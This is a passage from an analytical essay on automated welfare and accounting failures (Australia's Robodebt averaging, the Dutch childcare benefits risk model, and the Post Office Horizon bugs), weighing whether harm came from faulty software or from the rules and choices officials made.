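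If the woman's employer had given the right dates, the system would have averaged her pay over the 13 fortnights she worked and found no debt. Employers often had no reason to be so exact. Glenn gave the example of a student who works two weeks in every holiday, whose employer may record one period from the first day to the last. Ms H, who complained to Glenn's office, had left a job in November 2010 and told Centrelink so when she claimed benefits. Tax office records showed her working there for the whole financial year. She did not answer the first letter, and the department billed her for A$5,874.53, a debt it later reduced to zero.

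Averaging would have been harmless for people who earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, checked for such people in data that the government had given to the later public inquiry. According to ANU Reporter's summary of his findings, almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings while Robodebt was running, and many people were on benefit for only part of a year. Australian governments had contributed to this by amending the law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage people on benefits to take part-time and casual work. The findings do not mean that almost every debt was badly wrong, because small changes in pay would have caused small errors, some people had under-reported their earnings, and Glenn noted that averaging sometimes worked in a person's favour.

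### What Cabinet approved and what the department built

The code was the least at fault of the five levels, which run from the law down to daily operation. In 2022 Australia's government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, to examine the scheme. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quoted the commission's finding that the automation consisted of business rules, the department's written instructions for each case, and could not depart from them. Better evidence comes from the year before the online system existed. From July 2015 the department selected 100,000 cases for its staff to assess by hand. If a person did not reply, the officer averaged the annual figure, as the software later did. The department could therefore produce a false debt without the new software.

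The fault lay mainly in the specification, whose rules did not fit the law. The report *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, published in July 2023, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, did not give accurate results or comply with the income provisions of the Social Security Act 1991. It was much like the fault in the heating-allowance example, because in both cases officials treated an unanswered letter as confirmation of a guess.

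The scheme also had failures in daily operation, some of which would count as malfunctions. Letters went to addresses that people had left years before. Until 20 January 2017 the department left its compliance helpline number off the first letter. An officer wrongly decided that Ms H had worked the full year, and the department then mistakenly sent her a letter saying she need do nothing more. Some people complained that the system failed to recognise one employer under two names, for example when someone had reported earnings from "Maccas", the Australian nickname for McDonald's. The department could correct faults like these without giving up averaging, and it did correct several.

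The policy level is more complicated because the ministers who approved the scheme did not see all of it. According to *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, officers of the Department of Human Services developed the proposal in late 2014 and early 2015. The Department of Social Services was also involved in drafting it. That department's lawyers had advised in 2014 that calculating entitlements by averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. On 20 February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, authorised Human Services to develop the proposal further. A Cabinet committee on spending approved the proposal on 25 March.

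The Royal Commission found that the document put to that committee did not disclose the averaging or the legal obstacle to it, and that these omissions were apt to mislead Cabinet. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later established how the averaging came to be left out. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. He knew it would, and he told investigators that he had changed the wording of the proposal to give that impression.

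The system could therefore be judged against two specifications. It did what the department's business rules required, but it also did something that the proposal approved by ministers had left out, and a member of the committee could fairly have called that a departure from the specification. England's exam algorithm had no such discrepancy, because Ofqual had told Downing Street in advance roughly what its formula would do.

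### The statements of January 2017

Alan Tudge, the human services minister, was on leave when the complaints reached the front pages, so Christian Porter, the social services minister, dealt with reporters. In *Centrelink Debt*, a transcript of the exchange, Porter called the scheme a success story that was "working exceptionally well". The department had completed 169,000 reviews and received 276 complaints, a rate of 0.16%. It had identified A$300 million owed to taxpayers and was on course for A$4 billion over four years. Its letters had led to a debt in 80% of cases.

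A reporter then asked about the central problem, saying that people report their income by the fortnight but the system divides a year's income into equal parts. Porter answered by repeating that 80% of the letters had resulted in a debt.

The answer was circular. When somebody ignored the letter, the system averaged their annual income, and if this produced a debt, the case counted towards the 80%. The woman in the example would have been one of Porter's successes. A high rate of debts could not show that averaging was accurate, because averaging had produced some of them.

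The scheme's opponents focused on the other 20%. Linda Burney, Labor's spokeswoman on human services, said the system was making at least one mistake in five, and a spokesman for the Community and Public Sector Union, which represents government staff, made a similar point. Glenn rejected this reading, saying the 20% were people who had explained the discrepancy after getting the letter and whom the department had not charged. Under the old manual process the share had been similar, at about 17% to 26%.

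Glenn was right about that figure, but it means that wrongful debts would be among the 80%, where neither side was counting them. For example, in five cases from his review, the department first asked for a total of A$16,211, but after reassessment the five people owed A$1,210. They had all complained to the Ombudsman, so their cases can't be used to estimate how often the system was wrong.

The low number of complaints was not good evidence either, because the department had not clearly told people about averaging, so they could not easily object to it. A security guard whom Glenn called Mr S went online and accepted the tax office's figure because it was correct for the year. He did not know that the system would spread it across fortnights when he had not worked. He got a bill for A$3,777.43, which the department later cancelled.

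When Tudge returned from leave, he took the same position as Porter. The New Daily's *Centrelink saga* quoted him as saying, "The system is working and we will continue with that system." He added that he knew of nobody who was completely convinced that they owed nothing and had still received a debt notice. In a statement quoted in The New Daily's *Centrelink debt system a 'success'*, he said that Centrelink was only doing what it had done for years, with more automation to complete more checks. The history in Glenn's review contradicts this, because the department had also stopped asking employers for records and made averaging the default.

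The union's spokesman disagreed with Tudge, saying the government had developed a system that "doesn't work" and should stop using it "until they can make it work". Burney called the scheme bad public policy, and in the same interview asked the government to suspend it and "get the algorithm right". Stopping the notices, as both demanded, would have helped people immediately. But their wording also implied that a repaired version of the system would be acceptable, and no repair to the code could have enabled the department to determine in which fortnight a person had earned the money.

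Kate Galloway, a legal academic, argued on her blog that if the system was working as designed, the government must have built a system that would wrongly raise debts. The minister, Tudge, had said only that it was working, and Galloway added "as designed". She left open whether the explanation was incompetence or an attempt to undermine social security.

Her argument holds for the design, because the department specified averaging and its manual shows that it foresaw false debts. But there is no good evidence that anyone wanted people to pay money they did not owe. Officials seem to have tolerated the risk without measuring it. When Glenn's office asked for the department's modelling of how many debts would be too high or too low, the department replied that it had not done any.

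Ministers kept vouching for the scheme's accuracy after Tudge and Porter. According to the Goulburn Post, the Royal Commission found that Stuart Robert, who later became the responsible minister, had cited statistics on the accuracy of debts "which he knew could not be right". Robert welcomed the report and described himself as the minister who had worked to get legal advice and close the scheme.

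### The Ombudsman's review

Glenn's review, published in April 2017, tested the debts against the rules of the Department of Human Services (DHS) and the data it held, which engineers would call verification. He did not decide whether the rules were lawful. His main finding was that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". The A$5,850 debt in the example would be accurate by that test if the woman had not answered her letter.

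Glenn seems to go further in an appendix, where he wrote that the business rules "accurately capture the legislative and policy requirements". The surrounding passage is about how the system handled items such as leave pay, termination payments and allowances, and he added that the calculation depended on people entering their income for every unverified fortnight. He was not describing what happened when they entered nothing. But the sentence is easy to misread, and nine years later the National Anti-Corruption Commission summed up the review as finding that the scheme was operating consistently with legislative and policy requirements.

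The same appendix contained evidence for a different conclusion. Glenn explained that the law tests income by the fortnight and that annual tax data lack the detail to do this accurately. He also quoted the department's manual, which required staff to have evidence to claim that a legally recoverable debt existed. He concluded only that the department should test a sizeable sample of its debts and reconsider who should bear the risk when information was incomplete.

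His eight recommendations dealt mostly with letters, the helpline, the recovery fee and support for vulnerable people. The department had already paused the system in January 2017, and in February it had introduced clearer screens, given people 28 days from the date they received the letter and started accepting bank statements. It still used averaging for people who did not reply. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019), by then Michael Manthorpe, announced that the department had made significant progress on the recommendations. Seven months later, the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts.

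The Royal Commission found that the 2017 review had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and done "more harm than good", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. It reasoned that people who wanted the scheme to continue could use the review to deflect criticism. It also held that Glenn should have included a passage on legality that his office had drafted.

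Officials had also deceived the Ombudsman's office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services, left the 2014 legal advice out of her department's first reply to the Ombudsman. The department included the advice in its second reply, but said that the advice concerned a different proposal and that the department had since revised how it would use averaging. Wilson knew this was misleading. The deception explains much of the outcome, but not all of it, because by then the Ombudsman's office had the advice and knew that legality was in question.

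### From "cheats" to "victims"

In the first year of the online system, much of the press was discussing the people who received the debts rather than whether the software worked. Researchers at the University of New South Wales analysed how 42 Australian news articles from 2016 and 2023 portrayed these people. According to *From 'cheats' to 'victims'*, Scimex's media summary of their paper, the 2016 articles mostly presented them as cheats and frauds taking advantage of the system. By 2023 journalists were calling them victims and quoting them much more often.

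The study is small, and because it compares only 2016 with 2023, it can't show when or why the coverage changed. The researchers concluded that advocacy and getting people's own experiences into the media are important, but a class action, a change of government and the Royal Commission also came between those years. The 2016 articles are too early to show how journalists treated the ministers' statements of January 2017. The researchers also didn't compare descriptions of the system itself, so the study doesn't show whether reporters called Robodebt a malfunction or a policy.

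It does suggest that in 2016 many readers heard neither explanation. If the recipients had cheated, there was no fault in the system to explain. Porter encouraged the view that they had cheated. When a reporter asked whether the scheme was fair warning to people who had wrongly reported their income, he agreed that it was a warning. The Royal Commission later heard that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, the commission called on politicians to abandon the story of taxpayer versus welfare recipient.

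### Settlements, findings and sanctions

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. The government announced in November that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 decided to cancel the debts it had raised that way.

People who had received debt notices began a class action in November 2019, and in June 2021 Justice Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’* (2021) reports that he said it should have been obvious to the government that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income, but he was not convinced that it had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. He said one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

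In 2023 Catherine Holmes, who led the Robodebt Royal Commission, wrote of dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The commission recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that officials attach any legal advice on the point. It also wanted agencies to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts, and public servants to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

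Individual sanctions have been lighter. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in robodebt rollout* noted that the inquiry led to the referral of 16 people to the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of government staff. Holmes also referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses and reported in March 2026. It found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found against Withnell for misleading officials at Social Services, but was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might have persuaded him by then that the scheme needed no new legislation.

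The commission did not refer either of them for prosecution. It had made its findings on the balance of probabilities, and the admissions it relied on most cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It also made no recommendations because, it said, agencies had already implemented the relevant ones from the Royal Commission.

SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reported that the commission had attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the findings cleared him of misleading Cabinet.

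On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court set aside its 2021 orders and approved a new settlement. The government agreed to pay A$475 million in compensation on top of the original A$112 million, plus A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The claimants had appealed against the first settlement after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence. They added a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Because the parties settled, no court has tried that claim. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the government had pursued for a debt.

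Justice Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, wrote that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. He called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" and accused the people who created it of contempt for individual rights. He wrote that even if the scheme's lack of a proper legal basis was not clear in March 2015, it had certainly become clear by 2017, the year Tudge and Porter declared that the system was working.

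Porter had told reporters that the scheme would recover A$4 billion for the budget. According to The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026), it has instead cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. Under the timetable in Services Australia's notice *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026), people who choose a fixed sum should receive it by March 2027, and individually assessed payments should begin in mid-2028.

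## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal and the algorithm's part in it

The Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, a month after a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents claiming childcare benefit had suffered unprecedented injustice. The tax authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of them as fraudsters, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. As in Robodebt, officials used software to help recover public money. Robodebt's software calculated debts by a rule that officials had written down, but the Dutch risk classification model only chose which applications staff should check. It learned how to choose from earlier cases, so nobody had written down in advance whom it would select.

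This makes it harder to say that the system followed its specification. It is also unclear how much of the harm came through the model, since several other practices could ruin a family without it.

### Full recovery and the gross negligence label

Toeslagen, then the benefits office of the tax authority, pays childcare benefit in advance and settles the final amount later. According to Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the poorest families could get back up to 96% of their childcare costs, and families on high incomes 33.3%. From 2011 the government enforced the scheme more and more harshly. If a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or a parent paid their share late or only in part, the office could reclaim everything it had paid and stop the benefit.

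Suppose a mother's childcare costs €15,000 a year and the benefit covers 96% of it. She gets €14,400 and must pay the other €600 herself, but she pays only €500. If the office corrected only for the missing €100, it would reclaim €96. Under full recovery it reclaimed the whole €14,400, 150 times as much. A well-off mother who made the same mistake would have had to repay about €5,000, because she had received less.

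Staff could then make the debt harder to pay by giving a parent the label "intent or gross negligence", which barred her from repaying in instalments. Amnesty, drawing on the 2020 inquiry, reports that once staff had marked someone as a fraudster, she got this label by default if she had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000. Nobody checked what she had intended. The mother in the example is over both limits, so if an official had marked her as a fraudster, she would have owed the whole €14,400 at once. The office used the €3,000 limit to get through thousands of requests for repayment plans more quickly, since a clerk could apply it by looking at one number.

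Parents who went to court got little help for years. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, upheld full recovery until October 2019, when it changed its reading of the law. It did so without a new statute, which suggests that the old one had never strictly required full recovery. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, partly attributed the scandal and its long duration to weak control by parliament and the courts.

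None of this needed a machine-learning model. Full recovery came from a reading of the law that officials applied and judges approved, and the €3,000 limit was an office rule.

### Investigations of whole groups

Staff also investigated entire groups of parents. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials as CAF, to find people who organised benefit fraud. The team concentrated on childcare agencies, and therefore on the parents who used them. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the benefits office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families.

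These investigations usually started with a tip, for example from the police or another part of the tax authority. Staff then searched the office's databases for more information about the parents. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) described these searches in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. From 2013, staff also searched for the parents' nationalities, because they believed that a group with the same background might be a sign of organised abuse. The authority found no evidence that this information had ever helped a fraud investigation.

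In 2014 the benefits office went further, with two searches that selected applicants by nationality. Tax inspectors had found false claims for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people, all filed from one internet address linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. In January the benefits office responded by retrieving the records of everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. Its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. In February, after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again, it retrieved the records of 363 Bulgarian applicants for childcare benefit. It considered 246 of them risky and decided to send those applicants a letter.

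The evidence does not quite support Amnesty International's statement that the Ghanaian case resulted in an investigation of all 6,047 people. The tax authority said that it had investigated no further after the search. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm this, but it found the search itself discriminatory. An employee had chosen the nationality and requested the data, so machine learning played no part in this discrimination.

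### How the model chose applications

The benefits office ran the risk classification model every month from April 2013 to November 2019, shortly before paying out rent and childcare benefits. The state secretary for finance explained the model to parliament in November 2021 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2021). Staff built it in 2013 from a list of indicators and a set of earlier applications that colleagues had judged correct or incorrect. The office also hired the consultancy Deloitte on 26 April 2013 to help develop the model further, according to a hearing transcript from the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament.

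Staff and data specialists drew up the indicators. For childcare benefit these included income, existing benefit debts, whether the parent had a partner, the number and ages of the children, the type of childcare and its distance from home. Another was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". A person with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as a yes, and a person with only Swedish nationality as a no.

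Training the model determined how much each indicator counted. If applications had more often proved wrong when the childcare was over 10 kilometres from home, for example, the model set a threshold at that distance and raised the score of anyone beyond it. A fact that was common among correct applications lowered the score. The office used the resulting scorecard to give every waiting application a total between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. In principle, staff checked everything above 0.8, then the next highest scores as time allowed.

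The official who did the check saw neither the score nor the reasons for it. She compared the application with the legal requirements and could ask the parent for documents. The model did not decide whether anyone was entitled to the benefit. New applicants got no money until she had finished, which sometimes took several months. Parents already on the benefit kept their old amount but had to wait for any increase.

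Hiding the score from officials kept it from swaying them, but it also meant they could not explain why the office had picked a parent's application. They could not easily notice that the model was sending them the same kind of family for a bad reason, and if they did, the office had no regular way for them to tell the data specialists.

### What the model learned from past decisions

The model learned which applications staff had judged incorrect, and those judgments could be wrong. In an invented example, staff check 1,000 applications from long-settled families and 1,000 from recent arrivals, and 100 in each group are incorrect. Staff also reject correct applications if the supporting papers go missing. This happens to 5% of the 900 correct applications from settled families, or 45, and to 20% of the 900 from recent arrivals, or 180. The records therefore show 145 incorrect applications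 from settled families and 280 from recent arrivals. A model trained on these records would treat recent arrivals as almost twice as risky, although both groups submitted the same number of incorrect applications.

Nobody has measured how far this happened in the Dutch model, but the conditions for it existed. The Ministerie van Financiën admitted that staff had wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly. It also said that applications checked after the model selected them were later used as training examples. Over the years, the office added some randomly chosen applications. This would reduce the bias from training only on applications the model had selected, but it would not fix the errors of staff who judged the random cases by the same faulty procedure.

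In April 2022 the ministry published figures on the people whose applications had been checked by staff. The table gives average figures for childcare benefit from 2015 to 2019, taken from *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*.

| | Applications selected by the model | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
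| Number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the childcare | 147 | 57 |
| Distance from home to childcare | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

The selected parents were much poorer than the others and mostly single. The ministry attributed part of the difference to the benefit itself, because people on low incomes receive the largest amounts and so can build up the largest debts. This is a reasonable point about the size of debts, but the model was supposed to estimate whether an application was wrong, not how much money was at stake.

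The model's treatment of nationality depended on both written choices and learned patterns. Staff included the citizenship indicator because a Bulgarian criminal group had recently defrauded the benefits system and because they had found that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the indicator. After hearing the office's explanation, he concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in effect. Officials had therefore been told that the rules could discriminate, and they kept the indicator for another five years.

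Training then gradually reduced the indicator's weight, as the model received more examples of correct applications from foreign nationals. In October 2018 the office dropped the indicator from the childcare model because it no longer helped to predict errors, and after April 2019 the office dropped it from the rent model too. The clearest case of discrimination in the model therefore began with a staff decision, which training helped to reverse.

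The pattern continued after the indicator was removed. In one month of 2019, after the change, 21.2% of the thousand highest-scoring childcare applicants had no Dutch nationality, compared with 4.5% of the rest. This gap was about as wide as the average for the whole period, so other indicators must have produced it. One candidate is the age of a person's citizen service number, which residents receive when they are born or arrive. According to the office's documentation, this was meant to show how long someone had been in the Netherlands. Half of the selected childcare applicants had had their number for two years or less, while the median for all recipients was 28 years. Staff had chosen this indicator too, though nobody had written that it should stand in for nationality.

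The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that using citizenship as a risk indicator was unlawful and discriminatory because citizenship was a poor guide to entitlement. A German registered with a Dutch municipality, or a Ghanaian with a valid residence permit, could be fully entitled to childcare benefit and still receive a higher risk score. An indicator of lawful residence would have been more accurate and less intrusive. The authority did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International disagreed and called the model racial profiling, because it regards nationality as part of ethnicity and saw the indicator as evidence of the designers' assumptions about foreigners. Despite this legal disagreement, both accounts place the fault in a choice that people made.

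### Whether the model followed its specification

If the specification was to find applications resembling those that staff had previously corrected, the model seems to have followed it. The unfair pattern would then be a fault in the specification, because staff had chosen a poor standard for the model to imitate. If the specification was to find applications that were wrong, it is much less certain that the model followed it. To test that, the office would have needed a set of applications that it had checked for errors independently of its usual procedure.

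Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the applications that the model selected. Like the Australian minister's claim that 80% of Robodebt letters had led to a debt, this figure partly counts people who did not answer. It shows that the model was good at predicting what the office would do to an application, but not that it was good at predicting whether parents were entitled to the benefit.

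The office evaluated the model's technical performance, the handling of cases and the financial yield. But the Ministerie van Financiën conceded that until late 2019 nobody had properly considered the model's purpose and its output as a whole. In engineering terms, the office had done some verification and hardly any validation. It approved the assessment of the model's privacy risks in March 2021, more than a year after it had last used the model to select applications.

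Officials also confused the model's stated purpose, finding applications with a higher chance of errors, with detecting fraud, according to the parliamentary inquiry that reported in February 2024. The ministry's 2022 analysis showed that staff had also used risk scores outside the monthly checks, adding them to files handled by a screening team that was involved in starting CAF investigations. Other staff used the scores to help select addresses for joint inspections, and in work on terrorist financing. This comes closer to a malfunction of the whole system than anything in the model's calculations, though the people using the scores were responsible for it.

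The description "it did what it was told" fits a learned model less neatly than it fits Ofqual's formula or Robodebt's averaging. Staff had specified the indicators and the training examples, but not the combination that put poor single parents at the top of the list. They could have discovered this effect at any time by comparing the selected parents with the rest, as the ministry eventually did.

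### How much of the harm went through the model

The benefits office has since tried to find out what happened to the people the model selected. Its study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counted about 26,000 selected childcare applications and 67,000 selected rent applications. After 3,085 of the childcare selections, or 12%, staff gave the parent the label of intent or gross negligence. They imposed 136 fines.

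These applications came from more than 80,000 people, and by January 2024 the government's compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the scandal. According to Amnesty International, about 19,000 parents had received compensation by June 2021. The 5,500 people selected by the model would make up only 29% of that early total, and a smaller share of any later one. Some of them may also have been harmed by a group investigation or another check, but the figure leaves out families who came under suspicion because somebody passed on a risk score.

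The study compared 600 childcare applications that the model had selected with 600 that the office had checked under a cruder rule, which treated every large benefit as a high risk. Staff who had not worked on the original cases went through the files, and two professors reviewed the method. Excluding the applications that the researchers had picked because the parents were recognised victims, 146 of 500 in the model's group came from recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the other group.

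If parents did not reply in full to the office's first letter, the law required it to send a reminder and wait for the deadline to pass before stopping the benefit. The files showed that it sent a reminder in 71 of 221 such cases selected by the model, and in 14 of 197 selected under the cruder rule. Sometimes it stopped the benefit on the day it sent the reminder. Officials took silence as evidence against the person, as in the heating-allowance example and Robodebt, but here they did so by hand.

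The study found no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. The office was examining its own conduct, and the researchers deliberately did not ask whether any selection or decision had been right, but the numbers are persuasive on whether treatment was harsher. The model's group did fare worse in one respect, as staff marked 233 of the 600 for a manual check of every future change, compared with 186 in the other group. This seldom led to new demands for evidence.

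The harsh rules would have done great damage under any method of selection, but the model made that damage fall more heavily on certain people, even if everyone selected was then treated equally. If an office is too harsh with everyone it checks, a method that mostly picks poor single parents concentrates the harm on them. Biased selection without full recovery would have meant delays, paperwork and insulting suspicion, but full recovery meant that a family could lose its home.

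### An algorithm scandal or a political one

Some accounts give the model a much larger role than this. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, wrote that discrimination and other abuses around the algorithm had led to the cabinet's fall. Bouwmeester wrote as if the algorithm had mistaken about 26,000 people for deliberate fraudsters. The model only produced lists of applications for staff to check, and did not classify anyone as a fraudster. Those lists also contained about 26,000 childcare applications, but that figure counts checks, not false accusations. Bouwmeester added that the algorithm had disproportionately targeted minorities with a second nationality. But the model gave Dutch citizens with a second nationality the same score on citizenship as other Dutch citizens. Staff, not the model, looked up second nationalities when searching for organised fraud.

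When the Dutch government resigned in January 2021, the headlines that Amnesty cites from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and *The Economist* all called the affair a benefits scandal, rather than claiming that an AI had toppled the government. The title of Amnesty's report, *Xenophobic Machines*, attributes the hostility to the software, and one chapter is headed "Discrimination by design". The text is more careful, describing the model as a "small but important" aspect of the affair, and it does not argue that all the harm came from discrimination.

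The parliamentary inquiries spread the blame more widely. The first, *Unprecedented Injustice* (December 2020), criticised ministries, parliament and the courts, as did the second in February 2024. The second inquiry also found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. But the model was one of eight case studies on risk-based checks, and the inquiry also found that financial choices played a large part in the hardening of fraud policy. Amnesty mentions one such choice, a requirement that the tax authority recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its new detection methods.

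Calling this an algorithm scandal can hide political choices as effectively as calling it an error. A minister can promise to switch off a biased model without promising to stop reclaiming benefits in full, and blaming the model gives readers no reason to ask why judges approved the debts. Alex Brenninkmeijer, a former national ombudsman, also objected to the language of error. In December 2020 the newspaper *Trouw* reported that he saw the affair as a failing system rather than an industrial accident.

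The opposite complaint also has some merit. *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, an article on the philosophy of technology, argues that automated discrimination was an important problem in the affair and that journalism does not always pay enough attention to the technology. Events after Amnesty's report support this, because attention to the algorithm led people to the officials behind it. The day after the report was published in October 2021, the MP Renske Leijten asked the government to make the selection system public. A month later the ministry sent parliament more than 70 documents, with an account of who had chosen the indicators and why.

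Officials also had to correct earlier denials. In July 2017 the tax authority told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office acknowledged that the first statement was incorrect and the second incomplete. The state secretaries for finance sent parliament another correction on 11 May 2020 and referred to it that October in *Brief van de Staatsecretarissen van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2020). *Trouw* reported the news under a headline saying that there had been ethnic profiling after all. MPs later asked why the previous state secretary had said that the screening team did not use the model in CAF investigations. The new state secretary, De Vries (2022), answered that June.

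Officials seldom called any of this a technical failure. The tax authority admitted that it had "gone too far" in fighting fraud. The state secretary was vaguer in a November 2021 letter, writing that some bias in the working and use of the model could not be ruled out and explaining bias as a possible "disturbance" in the results. Readers could take that to mean that something had interfered with a sound model. But in the same letter she described staff choosing the citizenship indicator on purpose, and the data protection authority had found its use discriminatory more than a year earlier.

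### Resignation, prosecution and compensation

The cabinet resigned collectively, and no official has been convicted for the scandal. On 7 January 2021, eight days before the resignation, *Trouw* reported that prosecutors would not open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection authority fined the tax authority in December 2021, a payment from one public body to another. But the people who had run the model did have to answer for it in public. In 2023 the second inquiry questioned the official responsible for the benefits office's enforcement and intelligence team from 2011 to 2018 (Tweede Kamer, 2023) and a former manager of the Deloitte project.

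In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021 about 42,000 parents had come forward. Compensation soon fell behind because the procedure was complicated, the authorities did not cooperate well and politicians kept changing their demands. The scheme covers parents who suffered from the office's prejudice or from harsh rules, whether or not the model had selected them.

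People do not receive compensation merely because the model selected them. In 2021, Amnesty asked the government to compensate people for the discrimination itself. As of December 2024, more than four years after the office shut the model down, the government had still not decided whether it owed them anything for that.

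## Cases in which the software really was faulty

In England's exam grades, Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, most of the harm came from rules and choices that people had made. But "malfunction" is not always an excuse. For most of two decades, the British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, had bugs that could make money seem to be missing from a branch. The Post Office told courts that Horizon was reliable, and it prosecuted people who ran the branches.

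### Shortfalls that Horizon created

Subpostmasters run local post offices under contract. The technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the system they used. Horizon was introduced in 2000 and replaced by an online version in 2010, according to Fraser (2019), the High Court judge who heard subpostmasters' claims against the Post Office. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster compared the cash in the branch with the amount Horizon calculated should be there. If the branch had less, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the shortfall.

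In October 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, in Scotland, moved £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch that she also ran. When she recorded its arrival, the screen seemed to stick, so she kept pressing the enter key, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The smaller branch's accounts showed £32,000 coming in, so it appeared to be £24,000 short. Nobody had specified that one delivery should count as four, which makes this a malfunction in the narrow sense. Fujitsu then looked for the same fault elsewhere and found 112 instances going back to 2010.

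Other bugs were harder for branches to notice. The first entry in Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to the judgment, is a mismatch between receipts and payments. In 2010 this bug removed discrepancies from the screens of about 60 branches but left them in the Post Office's central records. Staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu who met to discuss the bug warned in their notes that if it became widely known, it could damage confidence in Horizon and affect court cases in which branches were disputing its figures.

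The bugs produced false figures, and the Post Office's own rules turned them into debts. Horizon had no option for disputing a shortfall. To go on trading, a subpostmaster had to pay it or accept it as a debt, and then dispute it through a helpline. This procedure was a design choice. According to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), a summary by a group of barristers, the subpostmasters blamed bugs, other problems with the system, and the training they had received.

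### What the Post Office said about the bugs

The Post Office brought many of the prosecutions itself, for theft, fraud or false accounting, and often relied on Horizon's figures. Courts in England and Wales presumed that a computer had worked properly unless there was evidence that it had not. Fujitsu held most of that evidence in a log of known errors and its support staff's records, which subpostmasters could not see. Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years.

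Senior managers knew about some of the bugs by July 2013, when forensic accountants working for the Post Office reported that defects had affected 76 branches. That month Paula Vennells, the chief executive, told colleagues that she had asked her husband for a less emotive word than "bug" and he had suggested "exception" or "anomaly". The barrister Simon Clarke also advised the Post Office that month that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence in prosecutions without disclosing bugs he knew about. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters did not see this advice until 2020.

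A group of 555 subpostmasters sued, and the trial about Horizon itself began in March 2019. The Post Office claimed that the software was "robust", not that it was free of bugs. On the first day, the judge asked what "robust" meant, as quoted by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London (IALS, 2019). The court had to decide whether Horizon was robust and extremely unlikely to cause shortfalls in branches.

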